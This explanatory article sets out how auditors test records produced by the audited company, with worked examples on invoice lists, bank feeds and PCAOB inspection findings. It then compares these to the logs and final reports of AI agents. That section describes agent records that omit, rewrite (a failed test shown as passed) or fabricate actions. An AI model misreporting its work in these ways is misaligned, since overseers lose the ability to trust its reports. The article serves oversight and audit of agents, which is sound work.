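# Testing Records the Audited Party Produced: Company Reports and AI Agent Logs

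## How auditors rank evidence, and who writes an AI agent's records

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Some of the evidence for that opinion comes from other parties, such as the company's bank or customers, but much of it comes from the company itself, including sales lists, accounting system reports and meeting minutes. Auditors call any such report, list or data set "information produced by the entity" (IPE). Because the company has an interest in the audit's outcome and also makes honest mistakes, auditors follow rules about when they may rely on IPE.

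AI agents now raise the same difficulty. An agent is a program driven by a language model that acts by calling tools, for instance to send an email or book a ticket. The main evidence of what an agent did is usually a log written by the software that ran it. Auditors have worked for decades on how far to trust records that come from the party they are auditing.

### Quantity and quality

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards set by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard on evidence is *AS 1105*, whose latest amendments, according to the PCAOB, apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under this standard, the auditor must obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. Evidence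 is relevant if it bears on the question the auditor is asking, and reliable if the auditor can believe it. For example, a stock count from June can be reliable but not very relevant to the stock a company held in December.

An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error in the accounts is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. But under paragraph .05, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose the program that produces a company's sales report skips every order in a foreign currency. An auditor who reads two hundred pages of the report may feel much more confident than one who reads twenty, but neither will find any foreign-currency orders, because the same program produced every page.

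The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for audits of private American companies. Its *Proposed Statement on Auditing Standards Audit Evidence* (2019) takes this idea further by proposing to define sufficiency by how persuasive the evidence is. It argues that the amount of evidence alone may not show whether auditors have enough, now that they have automated tools and many new kinds of data.

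### What makes evidence reliable

Paragraph .08 ranks evidence by four comparisons that hold "in general". Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Company-produced information is more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies.

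The comparison about outside sources requires a source to be both knowledgeable and independent, and a source can be one without the other. A customer's receptionist has no motive to misstate what the customer owes but doesn't know the amount. The company's own sales director knows the amount but may have a bonus that depends on it. Independence matters even when everyone is honest. A customer keeps its books on its own system, so a fault in the company's software does not affect them, and comparing the two sets of records would miss an error only if the same error occurred in both.

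A control is a procedure or program rule meant to prevent or catch errors. Controls matter because the auditor cannot watch each entry go into the books. Many are automatic. For example, a payment program may reject any invoice that lacks a matching order. Automatic controls depend on IT general controls, which govern who can get into the systems, who can change the programs, and how the computers run. If any clerk can edit the payment program, an auditor who sees it reject bad invoices on one day has little evidence that it did so for the rest of the year.

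Direct evidence ranks higher because every pair of hands between the source and the auditor is a chance for something to go missing or change. This is why auditors use confirmations, in which a bank or a customer writes to the auditor and not to the company. For a company's cash balance, then, the bank's letter to the auditor comes first. The company's own cash ledger comes next if the auditor has tested the controls over it, and lower down if nobody has. The treasurer's recollection comes last. (Outside documents that reach the auditor through the company, such as a bank statement from the company's files, fall under a separate paragraph, .10A.)

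These rankings don't always hold. The PCAOB's *AU Section 326* (1980), which AS 1105 replaced, offered similar comparisons as presumptions with "important exceptions", and the international standard on evidence, ISA 500, gives the same warning. The UK version, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), tells auditors to consider, among other things, whether the company can influence an outside source through a relationship with it. It also ranks written evidence as more reliable than spoken evidence, a comparison that AS 1105 lacks, so notes taken during a meeting outrank a later oral account of it.

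### The rule for company-produced information

Auditors could not finish an audit without using information from inside the company, so paragraph .10 allows them to use company-produced information on two conditions. They must test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

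Information is accurate when what it records about each item is correct, and complete when it includes everything it should. An auditor can test a report directly, by comparing it with something else, or indirectly, by testing the controls over it. Testing the controls means establishing that the program builds the report correctly, that nobody could change the program without approval, and that the data going into it passed the proper checks. The auditor then infers that the reports the program produced in the period are sound. One set of tests can support many reports this way, but if the auditor finds that a control did not work, many reports can lose their support at once.

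In AU Section 326, the PCAOB warned that when significant information exists only in electronic form, false entries and changes to true ones may be more likely to go undetected. Testing the items directly may then not be enough, in which case the auditor also has to test controls.

A report can be accurate but not precise enough for an auditor's purpose. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company recorded January's sales in December to improve its results for the year. The auditor can't tell from a report of total sales by month, even if every total is correct, and needs a list of individual sales with their shipping dates.

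Auditors routinely question people, which they call inquiry, but a note to paragraph .17 bars them from basing a conclusion on inquiry alone. This applies both to figures in the accounts and to whether a control works. If a manager says that two people approve every payment, the auditor has a reason to check some payments. According to the FRC text, inquiry may reveal a misstatement (a manager who admits to an error is probably telling the truth), but inquiry alone does not ordinarily provide enough evidence that there is none.

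Paragraph .29 covers conflicting evidence. For example, a company's ledger may show that a customer owes $46,000, while the customer confirms only $40,000 in a letter to the auditor. The auditor must do whatever work is needed to resolve the difference, rather than simply accept the figure from the higher-ranking source, and then consider what the difference means for the rest of the audit. A $6,000 payment may have been in the post, in which case both records were correct on their own dates. But if the company's system failed to record a returned shipment, every other customer's balance is open to the same doubt.

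ISA 500 also calls for evidence of accuracy and completeness and for enough precision and detail, but only "as necessary in the circumstances". The AICPA's standard for private companies, AU-C 500, is based on the premise that auditors should evaluate information whatever its source (AICPA, *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 142*, 2023). *New auditing standard on audit evidence released*, from Becker, a firm that trains accountants, describes a similar "as necessary" test of completeness and accuracy. On 5 August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a draft revision of ISA 500 with stronger requirements for judging relevance and reliability (IAASB, 2026). Comments are open until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026), and the final standard is due in the fourth quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

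### Direction of testing

Paragraph .10 names two properties, accuracy and completeness. A third, occurrence, comes from paragraph .11's list of the claims that management makes when it presents a company's accounts. A record has this property if every item in it really happened. The auditor's starting point determines which of these properties a test can check.

Suppose an auditor has a wholesaler's sales ledger for a single day and has obtained that day's delivery receipts directly from the carrier.

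| Delivery | Company's sales ledger | Carrier's receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40 boxes | 40 boxes |
| 102 | 52 boxes | 25 boxes |
| 103 | 10 boxes | no receipt |
| 104 | no entry | 30 boxes |

An auditor who starts from the ledger picks an entry and looks for its receipt. The entry for delivery 101 matches its receipt. Delivery 102 happened, but the ledger has the wrong quantity, which is a failure of accuracy. Delivery 103 has no receipt, so it may never have occurred. The auditor then runs out of entries without finding delivery 104, which is not in the ledger. A larger sample would not have helped, because the auditor checked every entry.

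To test completeness, an auditor starts from the receipts and looks for each one in the ledger. The auditor will find that delivery 104 is missing from the ledger but will not check delivery 103, because it has no receipt.

Under the general rule in the PCAOB text of 1980, an auditor tests occurrence by selecting items in the accounts and searching for evidence of them. To test completeness, the auditor starts with evidence that an item ought to be in the accounts and checks whether it is. The FRC text treats the direction of the test as a question of relevance. An auditor who worries that a company has left out some of its debts learns nothing relevant by testing the debts on its list, and should look at evidence such as suppliers' statements and payments made after the year-end.

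A two-way reconciliation matches the two records in both directions to find entries that appear in only one. A mismatch doesn't prove an error. The customer may have collected delivery 103 in person, and delivery 104 may have been a transfer between two of the wholesaler's own warehouses rather than a sale. The method also misses any delivery absent from both records, such as a fifth delivery that the wholesaler's own van made and nobody entered in the ledger.

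### Who writes an agent's records

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model a task and a description of the tools it can use. When the model's reply contains a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run one of those tools, the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The harness also records what happened, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact.

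It writes the transcript, the step-by-step log of the model's messages, its tool calls and the results. At the end of the task, the model usually produces a final report, the agent's own account of what it did. In the auditor's ranking, the transcript is closer to the notes from the meeting, and the final report is closer to somebody's later account of it. The final report is also much like an answer to an inquiry and deserves about the same weight.

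Other parties may hold records of the same action. Suppose a company's travel agent, in the software sense, books a seat on a train.

| Writer | Its record of the booking | What that record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Messages, including a final report that the seat is booked | Whether the booking went through |
| The harness | The transcript, with the tool call and the reply it received | Anything the harness failed to write down |
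| The operator's other systems | A network log of the connection, a charge on the company card | What the traveller had asked for |
| The model provider | A stored copy of each request to the model and each reply | What the harness did with a reply |
| The railway | The booking in its own system | Whether a person or the agent used the account |

The operator is the company that runs the agent, and the model provider is the company that serves the language model over a network. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives particular weight to two of the operator's other systems: the authorization server, which issues permissions to act, and the gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

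Tool results in a transcript are easy to misread. When the railway's website returns "booking confirmed", the harness records the reply as a tool result. The words may be the railway's, but the auditor has only the harness's copy. Dai and colleagues therefore sort the material by who wrote it: the agent's own words, which they call narration; tool output that the harness recorded; and anything written by a party outside the harness. An auditor who wants the railway's own evidence has to get it from the railway, for the same reason that a bank should send its letter straight to the auditor.

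The auditor's three properties, completeness, accuracy and occurrence, apply to transcripts almost unchanged. Dai and colleagues name three ways an agent's record can be wrong, and each violates one of these properties. An omission leaves out something that happened, so the record is incomplete. A rewrite changes an entry, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one, so the record is inaccurate. A fabrication adds something that never happened, which violates occurrence.

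Completeness is hard to test because the auditor has to start from a source other than the records being tested. A company's sale normally leaves records with a customer and a bank, whether or not the company wants it to. Zhao points out that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, since nothing else records each action. The railway will have a record of the train booking, but if the agent opens a confidential personnel file while making the booking, no outside party receives anything. Unless the operator has set up a second record in advance, the auditor has no independent list of actions to start from. A very long transcript does not solve this, just as the extra pages in the sales report did not.

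Some developers protect the log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. This lets a reader detect changes made to earlier entries after the harness wrote them, but it doesn't show whether those entries were accurate when written.

In a financial audit, the audited party is the company. For an agent, Zhao treats it as the agent together with the team that runs it, which makes sense because the team chooses the harness and can change what it logs. A record is then independent if that party does not control its writer. By this definition, the email gateway's log is independent if a different team in the same firm runs the gateway. An auditor working under AS 1105 would not accept that, because independence under that standard means independence from the company, and the company produced the log. The same log can therefore be independent evidence when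 a firm checks one of its own teams, but not when a customer or regulator checks the firm. Similarly, the model provider's copy is an outside record for most operators, but not for a provider that runs agents on its own models.

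## A list of unpaid invoices, tested for completeness and accuracy

A company that sells on credit rarely collects everything its customers owe, so it estimates how much they will not pay. It subtracts this estimate, called the allowance for credit losses, from the amount it reports as owed. Many companies work out the allowance from a list of unpaid invoices sorted by age, because customers are less likely to pay an old invoice than a new one. The company's own software produces the list, so an auditor must test the list or the controls over it before using it to check the allowance.

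Suppose the auditor of an invented wholesaler receives the following list for 31 December. All the figures are invented too.

| Invoice | Date | Age | Amount | Loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 10 December | 21 days | $20,000 | 1% | $200 |
| 502 | 16 November | 45 days | $10,000 | 5% | $500 |
| 503 | 17 October | 75 days | $6,000 | 20% | $1,200 |
| 504 | 23 August | 130 days | $4,000 | 50% | $2,000 |
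| Total | | | $40,000 | | $3,900 |

The company expects to lose 1% of invoices up to 30 days old, 5% of those 31 to 60 days old, 20% of those 61 to 90 days old and 50% of anything older. The auditor tests those rates separately. Invoice 504 makes up a tenth of the total but more than half of the allowance, so omitting an old invoice or making it look new matters much more than a similar error in a recent one.

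### Where errors enter

The software builds the list when somebody asks for it, and the result depends on four parts. The source data are the invoices, payments and dates already in the system. The extraction logic is the query that selects and arranges the records. The parameters are the choices a user makes when running the report, such as the date it should describe. The last part is any changes people make after exporting the file, usually in a spreadsheet. The PCAOB staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) advises auditors to find out where a report's data come from and how the system generates the report.

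Here is one error for each part, with its effect on the wholesaler's list.

| Part | Error | Total of list | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no error) | | $40,000 | $3,900 |
| Source data | A clerk typed the date of invoice 504 as 23 December | $40,000 | $1,940 |
| Extraction logic | The query selects only "active" customers, and the customer on invoice 504 is "on hold" | $36,000 | $1,900 |
| Parameters | The user counted age from the due date, 30 days after the invoice date | $40,000 | $2,600 |
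| Changes after export | A manager moved invoice 504 to the 61–90 day column because the customer had promised to pay | $40,000 | $2,700 |

Each error makes the allowance too small, and only the faulty query changes the total.

None of them requires bad faith. The programmer who wrote the query may have wanted to keep dormant accounts off the screen. But companies often put a customer on hold because it has stopped paying, so the query drops invoices that the allowance is meant to cover. Counting age from the due date is reasonable in itself, but this company calculated its loss rates from lists that counted from the invoice date, and those rates don't fit a list that counts from the due date.

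### Testing the list directly

The auditor can start by adding up the list and comparing the total with the general ledger, the company's main set of accounts, which has a single balance for everything customers owe. If the ledger shows $40,000 and the list $36,000, the auditor will ask about the difference and should soon find that the list left out the customers on hold. This check is quick and covers the whole list, but it would miss the mistyped date, the due-date setting and the manager's change, because they affect the invoices' ages and not the amounts.

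To check accuracy, the auditor selects invoices from the list and compares each with the document behind it. The copy of invoice 504 is dated 23 August, but the list shows 23 December. The invoice is itself a company document, so a careful auditor will also want something the customer has signed, such as a delivery receipt. The auditor also checks how payments were recorded. If a customer pays its newest invoice and a clerk applies the money to its oldest, the customer's balance is right but the ages of its unpaid invoices are wrong. The auditor can catch this by reading the note that came with the payment.

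A test of completeness has to start from records outside the list. Suppose the wholesaler shipped goods worth $5,000 on 20 November and nobody sent an invoice. The sale is missing from both the list and the ledger, so their totals still agree. The auditor can find it by selecting shipping documents and looking for each shipment on the list or, if the customer has already paid, among the receipts. This only works if the shipping documents are complete. The PCAOB staff treat shipping documents that the company creates as company-produced information, so the auditor should at least check that their serial numbers run without gaps, or use the carrier's records instead.

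The auditor can recalculate the age of every invoice in a spreadsheet in a few minutes. If the list is set to count from the due date, it shows invoice 504 as 100 days old, while recalculating from the invoice date gives 130. The recalculation also reveals the manager's change, because an invoice dated 23 August does not belong in the 61–90 day column. It can't reveal the clerk's mistake, because eight days is the correct age for an invoice dated 23 December.

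An auditor who read the query would see the condition that limits the report to active customers. Many auditors can't read queries, so they bring in a colleague who specialises in IT. The auditor also needs a record of the parameters. Some systems print them on the first page of the report, and others show them only on screen to the person running it.

For this reason, auditors often watch an employee run the report and take the file before anyone opens it. They can then compare it with the version the company used for its allowance and find any changes made after export. Watching doesn't reveal errors in the query or the data, though, because those errors produce the same faulty list whether or not an auditor is present. Also, if the auditor asks in February for the list as it stood on 31 December, some systems will leave out invoices that customers paid in January.

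The purpose of the list determines which of these tests the auditor needs. An auditor who only wants to choose customers and ask them to confirm their balances can ignore the invoices' ages. When the auditor is testing the allowance, the dates of the old invoices matter most.

### Testing the controls instead

Testing a list directly provides evidence about only that list on that date, so an auditor who relies on many reports from the same system may do better to test the controls.

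The wholesaler's billing program might create an invoice whenever the warehouse records a shipment, and copy the date onto the invoice. That automated control would prevent both the unbilled sale and the mistyped date. Other controls depend on people. For example, a second employee might compare the spreadsheet with the system's version before the company calculates its allowance.

When an employee performs a control every week, the auditor has to check many weeks, because the employee may have been careful in March and rushed in December. A program treats the same input the same way every time, so one test may be enough for each kind of input it handles differently. For the invoice list, those kinds might be an ordinary invoice, a part payment, a credit note and an invoice to a customer on hold. An auditor who tested only an ordinary invoice to an active customer would have passed the faulty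 query.

This reasoning holds only if nobody altered the program during the year, so the auditor must also test the IT general controls, especially those over program changes. PCAOB inspectors review audits by the largest firms every year, and a report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026) describes an audit in which this testing was inadequate. KPMG's client, an industrial company, had a control that required it to test and approve each system change before the change went live. KPMG tested this control but did not evaluate how the responsible employee established that the company had properly tested and approved the changes. The inspectors concluded that this also made KPMG's test of an automated control over purchases insufficient, because that control used data from the same system. KPMG had also relied on a change control to support the reports used in a budget review, but it had done nothing beyond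 asking to find out whether the control covered those reports.

An automated control can also work correctly on wrong input. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026) describes a technology company whose program calculated revenue from contract start and end dates that employees typed in. Grant Thornton tested the calculation but did not test any controls over the dates. The same approach at the wholesaler would miss the mistyped date on invoice 504.

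Some controls consist of a person reading a report. If the wholesaler's credit manager reviews the overdue invoices each month and chases the late payers, the auditor may want to rely on that review. But even a careful manager can't chase a customer the query left out of the report. PCAOB staff told auditors in a 2013 alert, and the PCAOB repeated in 2024, that the effectiveness of such a review depends partly on the controls over the report. An auditor who relies on the review therefore has to test those controls as well as the review itself.

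If the general controls turn out not to work, the auditor can't rely on them and has to go back to testing the report directly.

### Carrying a test forward

An auditor who tested the list program last year may not have to repeat the whole test this year. Appendix B of AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing a company's internal controls, describes a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without testing its operation again. To do so, the auditor must keep testing the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, find them effective, and verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

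Auditors apply the same idea to report programs. In the first year, the wholesaler's auditor might have a specialist read the query and run each kind of invoice through it. In the second year, the auditor tests the general controls and obtains a system record of when the program last changed. If it hasn't changed since the first-year baseline test, the auditor can continue to rely on that test's result. Under Appendix B, the strategy suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, in a system that rarely changes and keeps reliable records of when each version went into use. It works especially well for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers change the code.

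An unchanged program can still start to produce errors. According to Appendix B, a control may depend on tables and settings outside the program, such as a table of rates used to calculate interest. The wholesaler's age bands may sit in such a table, where an employee can edit them without touching the program. The appendix also describes a control whose designer assumed that a file would hold only positive amounts, and which stops working when the company begins to post credits. If the wholesaler started to issue credit notes, a query that had been correct for years might put them in the wrong age column. The auditor therefore has to set a new baseline from time to time. Appendix B does not set an interval, but it says the auditor should consider, among other things, how good the IT controls are and how serious an error would be.

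For the invoice list, benchmarking saves work only on the extraction logic. The auditor still has to test this year's data, this year's parameters and anything people did in the spreadsheet.

### When another company runs the software

Many companies rent their accounting software. If a vendor runs the wholesaler's billing system, the wholesaler's auditor can't easily test the vendor's controls over program changes, and neither can the auditors of the vendor's other customers. Vendors therefore hire their own auditor, called the service auditor, to examine these controls and write one report that all the customers' auditors can use. If the controls are relevant to the customers' accounts, this is called a SOC 1 (System and Organization Controls) report. A type 1 report covers how the vendor's controls were designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over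 a period, so an auditor who wants to rely on the vendor's controls needs a type 2 report.

Such a report can replace the auditor's own tests at the vendor, but only within its scope. The PCAOB staff suggest that auditors ask whether it covers the controls relevant to the information they are using, and whether it excludes anything. If the vendor's SOC 1 report covers only the standard list of unpaid invoices, and the wholesaler uses a query that its own staff wrote, the auditor has to test that query another way. If the report ends in September and the wholesaler's year ends in December, the auditor also has to ask whether the vendor changed its controls in the last three months, and may need an updated report or further tests.

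Vendors also design their controls assuming that customers will do certain things themselves, such as removing access for employees who leave. The service auditor lists these "complementary user controls" in the report, and a customer's auditor who relies on the report has to test them. The PCAOB staff describe an audit of a company that used an outside firm to process and record its revenue. The auditor relied on controls over the transaction data from that firm but did not test whether the company's complementary controls worked. In another audit, the auditor tested employees' contributions to a company's benefit plan using data from the plan's record keeper, without testing the data or the controls over it.

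### What inspectors found

PCAOB inspectors select audits from each large firm, mostly ones they consider risky, and review parts of the auditor's files rather than repeat the audit. If they think they have found a deficiency, they send the firm a comment form, and the firm can reply. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of a public inspection report. A Part I.A finding means that, in the inspectors' view, the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

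PCAOB staff reported that about 17% of the comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles contained deficiencies in testing the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or other data and reports. This is a share of comment forms, not of audits reviewed or of all deficiencies found, since one form can lead to more than one published deficiency.

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives similar examples. Some auditors used a company's year-end stock list to test whether the stock existed, but never tested the list itself. Others searched for fraud by examining selected accounting entries without sufficiently testing whether the set they selected from was complete. Some auditors also did not sufficiently test the reports behind significant assumptions in the allowance for credit losses.

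The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026, from 2025 inspections that mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts. The table shows how many audits had a Part I.A finding that the firm did not sufficiently test data or reports it used in its own detailed tests. The figures are from the PCAOB's reports on Grant Thornton, BDO (*2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C*, 2026) and Deloitte (2026).

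| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | 9 of 29 audits | 6 of 30 | 5 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 3 of 28 | 2 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Deloitte | 3 of 56 | 2 of 63 | 1 of 64 |

The PCAOB lists a related failure among KPMG's most frequent ones. In some audits, the firm did not sufficiently test the controls over reports that the audited company used in its own controls. Inspectors found this failure in eight audits in 2023, five in 2024 and three in 2025.

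Many of the findings concern testing that auditors omitted. Two of Grant Thornton's clients recorded revenue based on hours worked, and the firm used the hours from their time systems without adequately testing them. BDO did the same with payroll information at a health care company, and Deloitte did so with a report on customer discounts.

In another Grant Thornton audit, the client's sales ran through several highly automated systems, and the client had identified its general controls over those systems as ineffective. Grant Thornton used reports from the systems to test deductions from revenue, even though it relied on those same controls to support the reports. To test gross revenue, the auditors tested only transactions they had initiated themselves, not any made by regular customers. That test could show how a program handles an order, but not whether the orders in the company's records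 really happened.

One KPMG client obtained data on its customers' usage from an outside party, adjusted the data and loaded them into one of its systems. It later extracted some of the data to help calculate how quickly to write off certain project costs. KPMG tested no controls over the adjustments. It selected the automated controls over loading and extraction for testing, but did nothing that gave sufficient evidence that they worked. It did not test how the client had programmed them, much as the wholesaler's auditor might accept the list of invoices without reading the query that produced it.

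A case in the PCAOB (2026) report on PwC resembles the manager's change to the spreadsheet. The audited company forecast cash flows for its long-lived assets and leases to check whether they had lost value. It started from a profit and loss report and adjusted the figures for certain expenses. PwC tested a control in which someone reviewed the reports for accuracy and completeness, but it neither evaluated how the reviewer judged the adjustments nor tested the adjustments directly.

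Untested controls can also weaken other parts of an audit. Auditors who believe that a control works usually select fewer items for their detailed tests. In several of these audits, inspectors found that the firm had not properly tested the control and that its samples were therefore too small.

### How far to trust the improvement

The share of audits with any Part I.A finding at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

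The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) offers another explanation, that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The rate fell from 20% to 8% in 2025, while the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17%. The post puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall at 1 in 14,000. When rates fell the year before, the PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement, but it released none this time. The post describes the case for intervention by the board or the SEC as speculative, because the process is confidential.

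The calculation rules out chance in the sampling, but not a change in what inspectors examined. The PCAOB warns in each inspection report that its mix of audits and audit areas varies, and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

The improvement is also uneven. In Part I.A of the inspection reports, citations of AS 1105, the standard on evidence, fell from 20 in 2023 to 4 in 2025 at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC combined. At BDO and Grant Thornton they went from 23 to 22, although inspectors reviewed less than a third as many audits there in 2025. The decline at the larger firms may reflect better auditing or a more lenient regulator, but auditors at the two smaller firms were still relying on reports they had not properly tested.

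### Cost and paperwork

Companies and auditors often complain that this work is expensive and turns into paperwork. An employee may have to rerun every report while an auditor fills the audit file with screenshots of parameter screens and row counts. Those screenshots can still miss errors, since the wholesaler's settings would look correct even if the query behind them dropped every customer on hold.

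The PCAOB's standards and staff guidance address part of this complaint. Under AS 2201, auditors don't have to test every control, and they can generally skip redundant ones. Benchmarking spares them some repeat tests. The PCAOB staff also encourage auditors to link each test to a likely source of error, which for the wholesaler's allowance would mean starting with the old invoices rather than the screenshots. The staff have seen audit firms follow the good practice of keeping a central register of the reports used in an audit, with the testing approach and conclusion for each. A team that keeps one can avoid testing the same report twice.

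The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, argues in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not meant to be a comprehensive assessment of a firm. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 248 audits by BDO, Deloitte, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC, and their work led one company to restate its accounts. That error concerned the value of business units the company planned to sell, not an untested report.

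The PCAOB accepts that a deficiency does not prove a misstatement, but adds that its inspectors often can't tell whether there was one. They have the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to the company's books. Inspectors of the wholesaler's audit could see that nobody had read the query, but not that the query had left out invoice 504. The small number of restatements is therefore weak evidence that the untested reports were right.

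## Outside documents that reach the auditor through the company

A customer's purchase order comes from outside the company, but the auditor usually gets it from the company's files. The same is true of a bank statement that the accounts department downloaded, or a delivery receipt that the carrier emailed to the warehouse. These documents fall between outside and inside evidence in the auditor's ranking, because an outsider wrote them and the company could have changed them since. (An agent's harness has the same opportunity when it files a website's reply as a tool result.)

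An employee with ordinary editing software can change a $4,000 order into a $40,000 one. Orders can also change innocently, as when the wholesaler from the last section imports its customers' orders into its billing system with a program that drops some fields and rearranges others. The auditor may then see an order as a row in a table that no customer has ever looked at.

The PCAOB explains in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (Release 2024-007, 2024) that its standards had no specific requirements for outside information that auditors receive through the company. It adopted paragraph .10A of AS 1105 on 12 June 2024 to add such requirements.

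### The two steps

Paragraph .10A applies when the company gives the auditor electronic information it received from an outside source and the auditor uses that information as evidence. A footnote gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as examples. Some commenters wanted a more specific list, but the Board preferred a general description that would also fit new kinds of data.

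The auditor must first understand where the information came from and what the company did with it before the auditor received it. For the wholesaler's orders, this means finding out whether customers send them by email or type them into a website, where the company stores them, who can open the files, and what the import program changes.

The auditor must then do one of two things:

- test the information to determine whether the company modified it, and evaluate the effect of any changes; or
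- test the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it, including IT general controls where they apply.

The auditor tests the information by comparing it either with what the company originally received or with a copy obtained directly from the outside source. For example, the auditor might compare an order in the billing system with the order the customer sent, or the interest rates in a company's system with those from the US Treasury. The Board accepts both kinds of comparison, but the second is stronger because the customer's original order may also be in the company's files, where anyone who altered one copy could have altered the other.

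According to the PCAOB, a company that converts dates from the European format to the American one may leave the information just as reliable, but deleting records, or improperly altering a customer's details, an amount or a quantity, would make it less reliable. Whether a change is harmless can depend on details of the program. Correctly converting 05/01/2026, meaning 5 January, into 01/05/2026 is no concern for the auditor. But if the program leaves the digits unchanged and the American system reads them as 1 May, the payment will appear almost four months later than it happened.

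The test in paragraph .10A is narrower than the one for company-produced information, which must be accurate and complete. If a customer orders 500 boxes when it meant to order 50, the order is inaccurate, but a faithful copy of it still passes.

One commenter pointed out that companies often move, process and change outside information so much that it becomes their own. The paragraph doesn't define when this happens. The wholesaler's stored copy of an order clearly falls under .10A, and a monthly sales report its software builds from thousands of orders clearly falls under .10. But an auditor could argue either way about a table of imported orders with prices the company has added.

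### A bank feed, worked through

The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (1 October 2025) presents three cases. In the second, an auditor is checking whether the sales in a company's accounts happened. The auditor has assessed the risk of error as moderate and has identified no risk of fraud.

The auditor plans to compare recorded sales with customer payments, reasoning that a sale somebody paid for probably took place. With software, the auditor can check every sale that customers have paid for instead of taking a sample.

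The payment data come from the bank but reach the auditor through the company. Each day the company receives an automated feed of payments, converts it into a format its accounting system can record, and stores it in that system. The company also receives monthly bank statements through its online banking portal.

The auditor concludes that the payment data need testing because the company's system processes them and comparing them with sales does not show whether they are reliable. If somebody had entered a false sale and a matching false payment, the comparison would show no discrepancy, even if the auditor checked every sale instead of a sample.

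In the staff's first scenario, the auditor tests the information by comparing selected payments with the bank statements. The invented figures below show what this comparison can find.

| Payment | Company's payment data | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, $8,200 | 3 March, $8,200 |
| 2 | 10 March, $5,400 | 10 March, $4,500 |
| 3 | 17 March, $6,000 | no entry |
| 4 | no entry | 24 March, $7,100 |

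In the staff's version, every payment the auditor selects is like payment 1, so the auditor concludes that the data are reliable. Selecting payment 2 would have revealed a changed amount. Selecting payment 3 would have revealed a more serious problem, since the bank has no record of the money and the sale may be fictitious. Payment 4 is missing from the company's data, so the auditor can't select it, but this does little harm for this purpose because a missing payment can't make a false sale look real.

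The bank statements also reached the auditor through the company, so paragraph .10A applies to them too. The staff assume that the auditor has already evaluated them while auditing the company's cash and found them reliable, but don't specify how. One good way would be to ask the bank to confirm the balance and the month's transactions directly. Without a check like this, the auditor would only be comparing two files that the company had held.

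In the second scenario, the auditor tests the company's controls over receiving, converting and storing the feed, and finds them effective. The staff also allow auditors to combine the two approaches. An auditor who is already examining the company's internal controls for a separate opinion may be able to use that work here.

Sometimes the auditor's main test also shows whether the company changed the outside information. In the staff's third case, a tax manager downloads tax rates and types them into the company's tax system, which later exports them to a file for the auditor. While recalculating the company's tax expense, the auditor compares the rates in the file with those on the tax authorities' websites, so the auditor doesn't need a separate test for changes.

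### The objection about IT controls

The second step was different in the Board's June 2023 proposal, which would have required the auditor to test controls, "including information technology general controls and automated application controls", or else "test the company's procedures". The proposal did not include the words "where applicable".

The Center for Audit Quality (2023) supported the aim but objected to this wording in a comment letter. It read the proposal as requiring any auditor who chose to test controls to test IT controls as well, whatever the circumstances. It argued that testing IT controls would often be unnecessary because manual controls might provide enough evidence. At the wholesaler, for example, an employee might compare each imported order with the customer's email. An auditor who had found that comparison effective through testing would learn little more by testing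 controls over who could change the import program. The Center also argued that the proposal was inconsistent with AS 2201, which lets auditors choose which controls to test according to risk.

The other option was testing the company's procedures, but the Center could not tell what this meant or how it differed from testing controls, since the phrase appeared nowhere else in the PCAOB's standards. The proposal also did not seem to let auditors test the information itself, even though paragraph .10 already let them test a company's own reports directly. If a company had weak controls, its auditor might have had no permitted way to show that a customer order was genuine. The Center asked the Board to allow direct testing.

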